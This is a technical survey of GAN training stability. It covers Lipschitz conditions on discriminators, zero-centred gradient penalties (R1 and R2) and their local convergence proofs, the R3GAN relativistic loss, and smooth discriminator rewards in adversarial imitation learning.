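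Chu, Minami and Fukumizu (2020), in *Smoothness and Stability in GANs*, turned the idea into a theorem. They assume that the discriminator reaches its optimum before every generator update, so that the generator simply descends a fixed function of its weights. Gradient descent on such a function settles down if the function's gradient is Lipschitz with some constant $L$ and the step size is $1/L$. Settling down here means that the gradient shrinks to zero, which doesn't guarantee good images. Chu and colleagues proved that three conditions on the optimal discriminator, along with two on the generator, ensure this:

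- D1: its slope never exceeds some constant $\alpha$.
- D2: its slope changes gradually from one point to another, at a rate of at most $\beta_1$.
- D3: its slope at a fixed point changes gradually as the generated distribution moves, at a rate of at most $\beta_2$ per unit of Wasserstein distance.

The constant is then

$$L=\alpha B+A^2(\beta_1+\beta_2)$$

where $A$ bounds how fast the generator's images change with its weights, and $B$ bounds how fast that response itself changes. A steeper or more changeable discriminator raises $L$ and so requires smaller generator steps.

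The original and non-saturating losses violate all three conditions. The Wasserstein loss meets D1 by construction, with $\alpha=1$, but violates D2, and its status on D3 is unknown. The peaked critic $1-|x|$ shows why D1 isn't enough. Its slope flips sign at the real data, so a generated point that starts at 0.03 and moves by 0.1 per update alternates between 0.03 and −0.07 without ever reaching the real data at 0.

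In this theory, spectral normalization enforces D1, and with smooth activation functions it also enforces D2. Gradient penalties approximately enforce D3, because they resemble the first terms of an infinite series that would enforce it exactly. Chu and colleagues use this difference to explain why spectral normalization alone reportedly trains poorly with the Wasserstein loss, and why adding a gradient penalty can help.

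Their test supports the theory only loosely. They trained a very simple generator, a table of images with directly adjustable pixels, on CIFAR-10 with randomly chosen settings. The best FIDs came from learning rates between 1 and 1,000 times the theoretical value, and higher rates made the images steadily worse. This confirms that some threshold exists, but the range is too wide to help much in choosing a learning rate. Their theory also requires dividing a convolution's weights by its true spectral norm, the strict version of normalization that gave Lin and colleagues worse images.

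### A nearly linear loss

*How does Lipschitz Regularization Influence GAN Training?* (2018) proposes a third explanation, that a Lipschitz constraint matters mainly because of its effect on the loss function. A constrained discriminator can produce only a narrow range of scores, and any smooth loss function is nearly linear over a narrow range.

For example, the gradient of the non-saturating loss with respect to the score $a$ has size $1-\sigma(a)$. If scores range from −5 to 5, this size falls from 0.993 to 0.007, so the lowest-scoring image influences the generator about 150 times as strongly as the highest-scoring one. If scores range only from −0.1 to 0.1, it falls only from 0.525 to 0.475, and all images influence the generator almost equally.

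More generally, we can write a $K$-Lipschitz discriminator as $Kg$, where $g$ is 1-Lipschitz. With $\ell$ for the loss as a function of the score,

$$\ell(Kg)\approx \ell(0)+\ell'(0)\,K\,g$$

when $K$ is small. Apart from a constant, this is the Wasserstein loss multiplied by a number. *How does Lipschitz Regularization Influence GAN Training?* concludes that different losses succeed for the same reason, because they all become nearly linear. This would explain why the choice of loss mattered so little in the large comparisons. But the approximation requires a narrow range of scores, and the discriminators in the previous section had guaranteed limits of 648 and 1,024, which are much too loose to ensure one.

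### What the experiments can rule out

Fedus and colleagues trained non-saturating GANs with gradient penalties, and their results rule out the idea that the penalties help only by improving a Wasserstein estimate. The results don't show whether the benefit comes from lower discriminator slopes or a narrower range of scores, since a penalty produces both. The fixed-loss comparisons by Kurach and colleagues don't separate these explanations either, and they leave open a cause unrelated to Lipschitz limits. Layer normalization, which doesn't impose such a limit, was the best single normalization for the residual network on faces. It may help by keeping the gradients that reach the discriminator's weights at a workable size, which is how Lin and colleagues explain the benefit of spectral normalization.

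The measurements by Stanczuk and colleagues show that a GAN doesn't need an accurate estimate of the Wasserstein distance, and the blurry faces show that an accurate estimate of the distance between batches isn't enough. Neither result rules out the idea that WGAN critics give generators roughly the right directions. A generator learns from the critic's slope, not from the gap between its average scores on real and generated data, and the slope could still point towards the real data if the gap were ten times too small.

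*Lipschitz Generative Adversarial Nets* shows that an unconstrained discriminator can fail by giving the generator random gradients, but the parallel-lines experiment shows that this doesn't always happen. Both results can hold if the problem gets worse as the discriminator approaches its optimum, as the poor results with 100 discriminator updates suggest.

BigGAN's collapses rule out the simplest version of the smoothness explanation, that spectral normalization is enough to keep training stable. They are consistent with the theory of Chu and colleagues, which treats a slope limit as only one of three conditions for stability. R1's stabilizing effect also fits the theory, in which gradient penalties serve a separate purpose. The theory doesn't predict the lower image quality that came with R1, because it covers only whether the generator converges.

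Separating smoothness from near-linearity requires holding the limit on the discriminator fixed and changing only the shape of the loss. Brock and colleagues came close to doing this in BigGAN when they varied the margin of the hinge loss, the score beyond which the discriminator gains nothing more from an image. A larger margin makes the loss linear over a wider range of scores, and spectral normalization stops the discriminator from rescaling its scores to compensate. Halving the margin gave worse results, which fits the near-linear explanation. But raising it up to threefold didn't prevent collapse, and beyond that training became unstable, much as it did with the fully linear Wasserstein loss.

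## 2017 to 2026: zero-centred gradient penalties and proofs of local convergence

BigGAN stopped collapsing when Brock and colleagues added R1, a penalty that pushes the discriminator's slope on real images towards 0. WGAN-GP pushes the slope towards 1. The argument for 0 is based on convergence, not the Wasserstein distance. Once the generated images match the real ones, any slope that remains in the discriminator moves the generator away from that match. Under some assumptions, penalizing this slope provably makes training converge if it starts close enough to the equilibrium. Real training starts far from the equilibrium, where R1 alone sometimes fails.

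### A gradient penalty derived from noise

Arjovsky and Bottou had suggested adding random noise to the real and generated images so that their distributions overlap. But noise in thousands of dimensions makes the discriminator's training signal erratic, and averaging out the errors takes many noisy copies of each image. Roth, Nowozin and colleagues instead calculated the average effect of the noise, which turned out to be a gradient penalty (*Stabilizing Training of Generative Adversarial Networks through Regularization*, 2017).

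Suppose the noise $\xi$ has variance $\gamma$ in every direction. If $\gamma$ is small, the average of a smooth function $h$ over noisy copies of $x$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi[h(x+\xi)]\approx h(x)+\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\Delta h(x)$$

where the Laplacian $\Delta h$ is the sum of the second derivatives of $h$ in all directions. The first derivatives drop out because the noise is as likely to point one way as the other. The GAN objective averages $\log D$ over real images and $\log(1-D)$ over generated ones, and their Laplacians are

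$$\Delta\log D=\frac{\Delta D}{D}-\|\nabla\log D\|^2,\qquad \Delta\log(1-D)=-\frac{\Delta D}{1-D}-\|\nabla\log(1-D)\|^2$$

Computing $\Delta D$ for a deep network is expensive. Fortunately, the optimal discriminator satisfies $p_{\text{data}}/D=p_g/(1-D)$, so the two terms with $\Delta D$ cancel when we add up the contributions of all images. Only the squared gradients are left. In terms of the score $a$, where $D=\sigma(a)$, the noise reduces the discriminator's objective by

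$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[(1-D(x))^2\|\nabla a(x)\|^2\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}\big[D(x)^2\|\nabla a(x)\|^2\big]\Big)$$

Subtracting this amount during training imitates the noise without sampling any. The cancellation is exact only for the optimal discriminator, so Roth and colleagues describe the step from noise to penalty as heuristic. The weights also reduce the penalty where the discriminator is confident and correct. The weight is 0.25 for a real image with $D=0.5$, but 0.0001 for one with $D=0.99$.

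Roth and colleagues tested the penalty on seven clusters of points that lie on a flat plane in three-dimensional space. The GAN collapsed in every run after about 50,000 updates without the penalty, but trained well beyond 200,000 updates without collapsing when they added it, at several penalty strengths. The penalty made training take about 1.4 times as long. It also let them train image GANs known to be difficult, such as a DCGAN without normalization, although they judged the pictures by eye.

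They recommend starting with a strong penalty ($\gamma=2$), reducing it exponentially to 1% of that value, and leaving it out of the generator's loss. A generator that minimized the whole penalized objective would lower its loss by placing samples where the discriminator is steep, which destabilizes training near the end.

### A GAN with two weights

The noise argument explains why the penalized game has a sensible solution, but doesn't show whether gradient descent finds it. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin studied convergence in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018), using what is probably the simplest possible GAN. Every real data point is 0. The generator has one weight, $t$, and always outputs $t$. The discriminator also has one weight, $p$, and gives the input $x$ the score $a(x)=px$. The only equilibrium is $t=0$ and $p=0$, where the generator matches the data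 and the discriminator scores every input 0.

The real data always score 0, so the original GAN objective is a constant plus $\log(1-\sigma(pt))$. The generator lowers it and the discriminator raises it. With infinitely small steps, the two weights change at the rates

$$\dot t=\sigma(pt)\,p,\qquad \dot p=-\sigma(pt)\,t$$

The squared distance from the equilibrium, $t^2+p^2$, changes at the rate $2t\dot t+2p\dot p$, which is zero. The weights therefore circle the equilibrium and never get closer to it.

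For example, suppose training starts with the generator at $t=1$ and a flat discriminator. The discriminator learns to score the generated point below the data, so its slope becomes negative and the generator moves towards 0. The slope keeps steepening as long as $t$ is positive. It is steepest, at −1, when the generator reaches 0, so the generator overshoots. The slope starts to reverse only after that, and the same thing happens on the other side.

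To find out what happens with steps of finite size, we can linearize the system, which means replacing it with its best linear approximation near the equilibrium. There, $\sigma(pt)$ is close to 1/2, so

$$\begin{pmatrix}\dot t\\ \dot p\end{pmatrix}\approx J\begin{pmatrix}t\\ p\end{pmatrix},\qquad J=\begin{pmatrix}0&\tfrac12\\[2pt]-\tfrac12&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix $J$ is the Jacobian, which contains the derivative of each rate with respect to each weight. Its eigenvalues $\lambda$ satisfy $\lambda^2+\tfrac14=0$, so they are $\pm i/2$. The real part of an eigenvalue, which is zero here, gives the rate at which the error grows or shrinks, and the imaginary part gives the speed of rotation.

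If both networks update at the same time with step size $h$, each step multiplies the error by $I+hJ$, whose eigenvalues are $1\pm ih/2$. Both have absolute value $\sqrt{1+h^2/4}$, which is above 1 for every step size, so the error always grows. With $h=0.1$, it grows by a factor of 1.00125 per step, or about 3.5 over 1,000 steps. Halving the step size and taking 2,000 steps reduces the total growth to a factor of 1.9.

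Two common variations don't solve the problem. If the networks take turns updating, the linearized error neither grows nor shrinks (as long as the steps aren't very large), and in simulations the weights circled the equilibrium without converging. With the non-saturating loss and infinitely small steps, the weights spiral inwards, but their distance from the equilibrium shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{\text{time}}$, so getting ten times closer takes a hundred times as long.

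### Damping the rotation

Now add a penalty of $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}p^2$ to the discriminator's loss. The discriminator has slope $p$ everywhere, so this is half of $\gamma$ times its squared gradient norm at any point we choose. The rate for $p$ gains the term $-\gamma p$, and the Jacobian becomes

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}0&\tfrac12\\[2pt]-\tfrac12&-\gamma\end{pmatrix},\qquad \lambda=-\frac{\gamma}{2}\pm\sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4}-\frac14}$$

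Both eigenvalues now have negative real parts for any $\gamma$ above 0. The table gives the eigenvalues for several values of $\gamma$ and the factor by which each simultaneous step of size 0.1 eventually multiplies the error.

| Penalty strength $\gamma$ | Eigenvalues | Long-run factor per step | Path of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $\pm0.5i$ | 1.001 | spirals outwards |
| 0.5 | $-0.25\pm0.43i$ | 0.976 | spirals inwards |
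| 1 | $-0.5$ (twice) | 0.950 | approaches without rotating |
| 2 | $-0.13$ and $-1.87$ | 0.987 | approaches slowly |
| 5 | $-0.05$ and $-4.95$ | 0.995 | approaches very slowly |

With $\gamma=0.5$, the same 1,000 steps divide the error by more than ten billion instead of multiplying it by 3.5. At $\gamma=1$, the rotation disappears, and the game behaves like an ordinary minimization problem near the equilibrium.

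Stronger penalties slow training again. When $\gamma$ is large, the discriminator stays almost flat, with a slope of about $-t/(2\gamma)$, so the generator closes the remaining gap at a rate of only $1/(4\gamma)$. BigGAN's lower scores under a strong R1 penalty may have a related cause, although this example covers training speed rather than final image quality.

A penalty can also be too weak for the step size $h$. For $\gamma$ up to 1, simultaneous updates converge only if $h<4\gamma$, so with a step size of 0.1, $\gamma$ must exceed 0.025. This bound is why the convergence results below all require small enough learning rates.

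### Why a target slope of 1 prevents convergence

WGAN-GP penalizes $(|p|-1)^2$ in this example. With the usual weight of 10, the penalty changes a slope near 0 by about 20 times the step size at each critic update. This change doesn't shrink as the generator approaches the data, so the weights can't settle at the equilibrium at any fixed step size. Mescheder and colleagues say that a similar analysis covers DRAGAN.

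A clipped WGAN critic fails for a different reason. Its optimal slope is at one end of the permitted range when $t$ is positive and at the other end when $t$ is negative, so the slope has to jump each time the generator crosses the data, and a few gradient steps are not enough for that. Both results assume a fixed number of critic updates per generator update. A critic that stayed exactly optimal might avoid the problem.

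WGAN-GP nevertheless works well in practice, including on CIFAR-10, which Mescheder and colleagues found hard to reconcile with their result. They suggest that training might circle the equilibrium closely enough to produce good images. They also point out that a more flexible discriminator can have other equilibria. Suppose the score is $a(x)=px-cx^2$ with positive $c$, so that it peaks at the data when $p=0$. If the generator drifts away, the slope of the peak pushes it back. This adds a negative term to the upper-left entry of the Jacobian, which damps the rotation without any penalty. On points arranged in a circle, both WGAN-GP and unpenalized training produced a peaked discriminator like this, while zero-centred penalties produced a flat one.

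### The general theorem

Real discriminators have different slopes at different points, so we need to choose where to penalize them. Mescheder and colleagues proposed two options:

$$R_1=\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\|\nabla a(x)\|^2,\qquad R_2=\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}\|\nabla a(x)\|^2$$

R1 penalizes the discriminator's gradient on real data, and R2 penalizes it on generated data. Both omit the weights that Roth and colleagues derived, but the convergence proof also covers the weighted version.

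The two-weight GAN is relevant to images because photographs seem to occupy a thin surface in pixel space. Suppose the generator already reproduces that surface exactly. The discriminator's loss depends only on its scores at real and generated images, all of which lie on the surface, so nothing in the loss discourages a slope perpendicular to it. But such a slope would push generated images off the surface. R1 removes it. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* gives the same intuition: its 2019 analysis requires a zero gradient once the distributions match, because otherwise the generator oscillates. (A verifier has a different equilibrium, since it must go on scoring correct solutions above incorrect ones.)

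Unpenalized GANs do converge locally if the data have a density that fills the space around them, as a normal distribution does. Nagarajan and Kolter proved this in 2017 under some further conditions. Mescheder and colleagues extended the proof to data on thin surfaces by adding R1 or R2. Their theorem makes the following assumptions:

- Some setting of the generator's weights reproduces the data distribution exactly, and the equilibrium discriminator outputs 0 on the data and in a small region around them.
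- The loss, as a function of the score, has a non-zero slope and negative curvature at 0. The original GAN loss meets this condition, and a variant of the theorem covers the Wasserstein loss.
- Near the equilibrium, the weights that give the same networks form a smooth surface, and the discriminator can detect any small change in the generated distribution.

If these assumptions hold and the learning rate is small enough, simultaneous and alternating gradient descent both converge to the set of equilibria from any starting point in some neighbourhood of it. The error shrinks at least exponentially.

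The proof generalizes the two-by-two calculation. Leaving aside weight changes that don't affect either network's behaviour, the Jacobian at the equilibrium has the form

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}0&-K^{\top}\\ K&-Q\end{pmatrix}$$

The block $K$ describes how the discriminator's update responds to a change in the generator, and $Q$ describes how strongly the penalty and the loss pull the discriminator back. Let $(u,v)$ be an eigenvector of length 1. The two $K$ blocks contribute only to the imaginary part of its eigenvalue, so the real part is $-v^*Qv$, where $v^*$ is the conjugate transpose of $v$. The assumptions make $Q$ positive definite, so the real part is negative unless $v=0$. If $v$ were 0, the second row would give $Ku=0$, and $u would also be 0 because the discriminator detects every change in the generator. An eigenvector can't be zero, so every eigenvalue has a negative real part.

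R1 and R2 contribute the same amount to $Q$, because real and generated data are identical at the equilibrium. A local analysis therefore can't show which penalty is better, and it doesn't indicate how large the neighbourhood of convergence is. The theorem also assumes plain gradient descent on exact averages over all the data, whereas real training uses small batches and usually an adaptive optimizer such as Adam. Mescheder and colleagues left finite samples, and generators that can't match the data exactly, to future work.

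Mescheder et al. trained six small architectures on each of four two-dimensional distributions, chose the best settings for each method, and measured the Wasserstein distance to the data. R1 and R2 performed about equally well, and both did slightly better than WGAN-GP and unpenalized training. On larger problems, unpenalized GANs soon suffered mode collapse, while GANs with R1 trained stably on all 1,000 ImageNet categories at 128×128 pixels and on faces at 1024×1024.

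### R1 in StyleGAN

StyleGAN, a series of image generators known for its realistic faces, combines R1 with the non-saturating loss and made R1 a standard part of GAN training. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) write in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN* that this combination improves stability but affects the variety of the images. StyleGAN tries to restore variety by giving the discriminator a measure of how much the images in a batch differ, so it can detect a generator that keeps producing similar images. The effect of this measure seems modest. In an earlier GAN tested on 1,000 kinds of image, it raised the number of kinds produced from 857 to 881.

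The second version, StyleGAN2, also introduced lazy regularization, which saves computation by applying the penalty at only some updates. When Huang and colleagues applied R1 and R2 once every eight batches, FID became slightly worse on CIFAR-10 and on FFHQ, a collection of face photographs. Training failed to converge on several toy datasets, including a line, a circle and 25 clusters of points.

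They don't explain the failure, but the two-weight GAN suggests one possible cause. A penalty applied only every eighth step must be eight times as strong to keep the same average. Each penalized step then multiplies the discriminator's slope by roughly $1-8h\gamma$. If $h\gamma$ is above 1/4, this factor is below −1, so the penalty increases the slope's magnitude instead of reducing it. With a penalty at every step, this happens only when $h\gamma$ is above 2.

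### When R1 alone fails

Huang and colleagues set out to build R3GAN, a simple GAN without the many tricks that StyleGAN had accumulated. They first tested losses on StackedMNIST, where each image combines three handwritten digits in its three colour channels, giving 1,000 possible combinations. A separate classifier identifies the digits in the generated images, and its results are used to count how many combinations appear and to compute a Kullback–Leibler divergence that measures how unevenly the generator covers them. The generator and discriminator were small residual networks without normalization layers.

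| Loss | Penalties | Combinations produced (of 1,000) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relativistic | R1 and R2 | 1,000 | 0.078 |
| Ordinary GAN | R1 and R2 | 693 | 0.927 |
| Relativistic | R1 only | training diverged | – |
| Ordinary GAN | R1 only | training diverged | – |

Whether training was stable depended on the choice of penalty. Both runs with only R1 diverged early. For the relativistic loss, Huang and colleagues tried R1 strengths from 0.1 to 100, and none helped. The choice of loss determined how much variety the generator produced.

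In the failed runs, the discriminator's gradient exploded on generated images, where R1 doesn't apply. Suppose the real data sit at 0, and the discriminator's score is 0 within a distance of 1 and falls by 50 per unit of distance beyond that. R1 is zero for this discriminator. But a generated sample at 3 receives a gradient of size 50, and further training can make the slope steeper without increasing R1. R2 would penalize this slope. The problem can't occur in the two-weight GAN because its discriminator has the same slope everywhere, so a penalty at the real data also flattens it at the generated point.

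The convergence theorem avoids the problem by assuming that training starts near the equilibrium, where generated samples are close to the real ones and R1 keeps the slope small. In practice, generated samples look nothing like the real ones at the start of training, and a powerful discriminator can behave quite differently on the two. According to Huang and colleagues, *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* had already linked this kind of explosion to discriminators that memorize the real images.

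However, R1 alone doesn't always fail. StyleGAN relied on it for years, and when Huang and colleagues trained a version of StyleGAN2 without its special features on faces, using R1 but not R2, training was stable. They report that training often fails unless other conditions are met, such as a low learning rate without momentum and the absence of normalization layers. It isn't clear why R1 was enough for the stripped StyleGAN2 but not for the small networks on StackedMNIST, since the local theorem applies equally to both.

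With R1 and R2 together, the discriminator's average squared slope was about the same on real and generated data, even early in training. Huang and colleagues also begin with penalties ten times as strong as the final ones, because distributions that are far apart need more blurring. In the noise interpretation they rely on, R1 blurs the real distribution and R2 blurs the generated one. The right strength varies widely between datasets. They lower $\gamma$ from 150 to 15 for 256×256-pixel faces but from 0.05 to 0.005 for CIFAR-10, a 3,000-fold difference.

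### The relativistic loss

The relativistic loss, which Jolicoeur-Martineau introduced in 2018, compares each generated image with a real one. For a real image $x$ and a generated image $G(z)$, the discriminator minimizes

$$-\log\sigma\big(a(x)-a(G(z))\big)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry loss used for reward models, with the real image always the winner. The generator tries to reverse the comparison.

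An ordinary GAN loss scores each image on its own, so one boundary may separate all the real images from all the generated ones. The generator can then lower its loss by moving all its samples just across that boundary, perhaps to a single place. The relativistic loss instead compares each generated image with particular real images from across the dataset. Huang and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Sun, Fang and Schwing that the ordinary loss has exponentially many bad local minima, while the relativistic loss has none that correspond to missing kinds of image. The proof concerns only the loss, and gradient descent may still fail to find the minimum.

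Training with the relativistic loss does not converge without a penalty either. In the two-weight GAN, the real data always score 0, so the difference between the scores is $-pt$, and the objective differs from that of the ordinary GAN only by a constant. The eigenvalues are again $\pm i/2$ without a penalty, and adding R1 or R2 damps the rotation exactly as before.

Huang and colleagues then adapted the general theorem to relativistic GANs, whose loss depends only on differences between scores. The equilibrium discriminator may therefore output any constant on and around the data, not just 0. With the other assumptions and the proof nearly unchanged, they conclude that a relativistic GAN with either R1 or R2 converges locally. But the relativistic GAN with R1 alone diverged on StackedMNIST, even though it has the penalty the theorem requires. It evidently never got close enough to an equilibrium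 for the theorem to apply.

After finding a stable loss, Huang and colleagues rebuilt the networks in stages. They trained each version on 256×256-pixel faces from FFHQ until the discriminator had seen 5 million real images.

| Version | FID |
|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 7.52 |
| StyleGAN2 without its special features and tricks | 12.46 |
| New loss: relativistic, with R1 and R2 | 11.65 |
| Newer residual blocks in both networks | 9.95 |
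| Wider blocks with grouped convolutions | 7.05 |

After full training with tuned settings, R3GAN reached an FID of 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. It also covered somewhat more of the data's variety, with a recall of 0.49 against 0.43. On StackedMNIST, the final network produced all 1,000 combinations with a divergence of 0.029, while WGAN-GP produced 959 with a divergence of 0.73.

These results show that a GAN with little more than a good loss and modern networks can compete with the best. They are weaker evidence for the loss itself, which accounts for only 0.81 of the 5.41 points of FID gained after the tricks were removed. Huang and colleagues argue that the new loss made the better networks trainable. They may be right, but the comparison on faces can't confirm it because none of the five versions combines the newer networks with the old loss. They also had not yet tested R3GAN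 on ImageNet above 64×64 pixels or on text-to-image generation.

### Penalties without second derivatives

R1 and R2 become expensive in large networks because of the double differentiation. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Flow Models*, avoid it by measuring how much the score changes when they add a little noise to an image:

$$\|\nabla a(x)\|^2\approx\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\,\mathbb{E}_n\big[(a(x)-a(x+\epsilon n))^2\big]$$

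Here $n$ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers, and $\epsilon$ is 0.01. For small $\epsilon$, the change in score is approximately $\epsilon\, n\cdot\nabla a(x)$. The product $n\cdot\nabla a(x)$ has mean 0 and variance $\|\nabla a(x)\|^2$, so dividing the squared change by $\epsilon^2$ gives approximately the squared gradient norm on average. The formula approximates R1 when applied to real images and R2 when applied to generated images.

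This method needs only one extra evaluation of the discriminator for each penalized image, followed by ordinary backpropagation. Lin, Yang and colleagues save more computation by penalizing only a quarter of the images in each batch, which caused no loss of performance. Unlike lazy regularization, which applies no penalty for several updates in a row, their approach penalizes some images at every update.

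The finite-difference version avoids the second derivative, but its estimate is noisier. With a single noise vector, the estimate's standard deviation is $\sqrt2$ times its mean. Roth and colleagues replaced noise with a gradient penalty to avoid this kind of sampling error, and the finite-difference version reintroduces some of it.

It also measures the change in score between an image and its noisy copy, which is slightly different from the slope at a point. A 64×64-pixel colour image has 12,288 numbers, so the noisy copy is about $0.01\sqrt{12{,}288}\approx1.1$ away from the original. The penalty can therefore detect a sudden jump in the score between the two, like the jumps that gradient normalization creates, whereas an exact gradient at the original image can't.

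Lin, Yang and colleagues use the relativistic loss, which does not change when the same constant is added to every score. They therefore add a small penalty that keeps the scores of real and generated images centred on zero, much as Kirchner and colleagues did for their verifier.

*GAT* (2025), which extended R3GAN to transformers, reports that adversarial training from scratch diverged with a standard transformer, even with limits on the discriminator. It used a modified architecture and a separate pre-trained network to supply image features.

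Lin, Yang and colleagues argue that the generator keeps drifting because many ways of assigning noise vectors to images produce the same distribution of images, and the adversarial loss is the same for all of them. This is compatible with the theorem of Mescheder and colleagues, which guarantees convergence to a set of equilibria but doesn't account for the randomness of batches. The set can contain many assignments, and random errors could move the generator from one to another.

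Their remedy acts on the generator instead of the discriminator. They give the noise vector the same number of dimensions as the image and add a loss proportional to $\|G(z)-z\|^2$, the squared distance between the generator's input and output. Among the assignments that produce the right images, this loss favours the one that moves the noise the least. If the loss is too strong, the generator copies its input, so they reduce the loss's weight during training.

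The new loss has to be balanced against the gradient from the discriminator, whose size depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the strength of R1 and R2. This size makes little difference in an ordinary GAN, because adaptive optimizers rescale each update, but with two losses it determines which loss dominates. Lin, Yang and colleagues therefore divide the discriminator's gradient by a running average of its norm before passing it to the generator. This changes the gradient's size but not its direction, and it leaves the discriminator's scores unchanged.

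With these changes, a standard transformer generated 256×256-pixel ImageNet images in a single step with an FID of 2.38. Versions with 56 and 112 layers reached 2.08 and 1.94.

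## 2016 to 2025: limited discriminators as reward functions in imitation learning

Adversarial imitation learning differs from the GANs described so far because the discriminator doesn't pass its gradient to the learner. An agent, usually a simulated robot, tries to behave like an expert, and a discriminator scores how closely its actions resemble the expert's. The agent receives this score as a reward, as a prover does from a verifier. Researchers have long used gradient penalties and spectral normalization on these discriminators, so their experiments provide the first large body of evidence on whether such limits still help when the learner receives only scores.

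### Generative adversarial imitation learning

The simplest way to imitate an expert is to train a network to predict the expert's action in each situation. But small errors lead the agent into situations that the expert never faced, where its predictions are worse, so the errors build up. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, instead trained the agent to match the expert's whole distribution of situations and actions. Their method, GAIL, describes each moment by a state $s$, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints, and an action $a$, such as the forces applied to them. It repeats five steps:

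1. The agent acts in the simulator, and the program records each state and action.
2. The discriminator $D(s,a)$ estimates the probability that a pair came from the expert. One gradient step raises its output on the expert's pairs and lowers it on the agent's.
3. Each of the agent's pairs receives the reward $-\log(1-D(s,a))$, which is 0.11 at $D=0.1$ and 2.3 at $D=0.9$.
4. For each action, the program adds up the rewards from that moment on, multiplying a reward $k$ steps later by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1.
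5. A policy-gradient update changes the agent according to these totals. A limit on the KL divergence between the old and new policies keeps noisy estimates from changing the agent too much.

Ho and Ermon define $D$ the other way round, as the probability that a pair came from the agent. With an optimal discriminator, the agent minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its state-action pairs and the expert's, as in the original GAN. The algorithm does not limit the discriminator's slope.

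Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine control tasks, with demonstrations from agents trained on the true reward. On nearly all the larger simulated robots, it reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, however few demonstrations it had. On the hardest task, humanoid walking, it matched the expert every time, while a policy trained to predict the expert's actions directly never exceeded 60%. So a discriminator without a Lipschitz limit can train complex behaviour through its scores alone, at least if it is as small as theirs, which had two hidden layers of 100 units.

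### Reusing old experience

GAIL is an on-policy method: each update uses fresh behaviour from the current agent. It needed about as much time in the simulator as learning from the true reward. Off-policy methods reuse past behaviour from a replay buffer, which can reduce the number of interactions up to a hundredfold, but their training is much less stable. Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020) argued in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that a Lipschitz limit on the reward is necessary for off-policy adversarial imitation to work.

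Their agent has a value network $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the discounted total of future rewards. (Reinforcement-learning researchers call it a critic, hence "actor-critic" methods, but it has a different job from the WGAN critic.) In its simplest form, training pushes the value network towards

$$Q(s,a)\approx r(s,a)+\gamma\,Q(s',\mu(s'))$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state and $\mu$ is the policy, which picks one definite action per state. Because the target contains the network's own estimate, this is known as bootstrapping. The policy's weights $\theta$ then change in the direction

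$$\nabla_\theta\,\mu_\theta(s)\;\nabla_a Q(s,a)\Big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)}$$

The agent therefore follows a gradient with respect to its actions, but that gradient comes from the value network, and the discriminator supplies only a numerical score. This puts the method between an image GAN and a language model trained by policy gradient, which follows no gradient with respect to its outputs.

Blondé and colleagues also tried adding the discriminator's gradient to the policy update whenever it pointed in a direction similar to the value network's gradient. The two gradients were nearly perpendicular, so this almost never happened, and the addition brought no improvement. The discriminator's gradient indicates which action would score better now, without accounting for where that action leads.

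In their main test, they trained simulated robots on ten demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each. They used the WGAN-GP gradient penalty, applied on lines between the expert's pairs and pairs from the replay buffer. Without the penalty, the agents collected almost no reward. Spectral normalization helped slightly. Adding label smoothing, which replaces the discriminator's target of 1 for expert data with a random number between 0.7 and 1.2, helped considerably more, but the agents still fell far short of the expert. With the gradient penalty, they came close to the expert's performance, and label smoothing then added very little. The penalty made a substantial difference on every task except the easiest, balancing a double pendulum.

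When Blondé and colleagues repeated the test with on-policy GAIL, however, agents reached peak performance without a penalty. They got there sooner without it on two of the five tasks, while the penalty sped up learning on the other three, most clearly on the humanoid. On-policy GAIL, where the penalty was optional, is the set-up most like policy-gradient training of a language model.

### From a smooth reward to a smooth value function

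Blondé and colleagues attribute this difference to bootstrapping. A discriminator that memorizes the expert's data produces narrow peaks in the reward. GAIL adds up rewards over long stretches of actual behaviour, so one peak has little effect on the total. A bootstrapped value network can reproduce the peak and carry it into its estimates for earlier states, and training then moves the policy towards it.

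They also tried to prove that a Lipschitz reward gives a Lipschitz value function. The argument is easiest to follow by comparing two state-action pairs a distance $d$ apart. Suppose the environment and the policy are both deterministic, and let $K$ be the most that one step of the environment, followed by the policy's next choice, can stretch a distance. After $k$ steps, the two pairs are at most $K^k d$ apart. If the reward has Lipschitz constant $\delta$, their rewards differ by at most $\delta K^k d$. Discounting these differences and adding them up gives

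$$|Q(s_1,a_1)-Q(s_2,a_2)|\le \delta d\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(\gamma K)^k=\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma K}\,d$$

as long as $\gamma K<1$. With $\delta=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the value function's constant is at most 9.2 if $K=0.9$, and at most 100 if $K=1$. If $K=1.05$, the infinite sum diverges, and even for an episode of 200 steps the bound is about 59,000.

Blondé and colleagues give a smaller bound, $\delta/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2C}$, where $C$ combines the squared slopes of the environment and the policy. It is too small because their proof drops the cross terms of a squared sum. For example, if the state never changes and the reward equals the state, $\delta$ and $C$ are both 1. With $\gamma=0.99$, their formula gives 7.1, but the true value function has slope 100. The corrected bound still supports their qualitative point that a steep reward can make the value function even steeper.

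How much this explains depends on whether the assumptions hold. The reward has to be Lipschitz along the whole path, but a penalty constrains it only at sampled points. The result also describes the true value function, which the value network may approximate badly. Small differences grow when a robot is about to fall, so $K$ could easily exceed 1, and a smooth reward would then guarantee very little.

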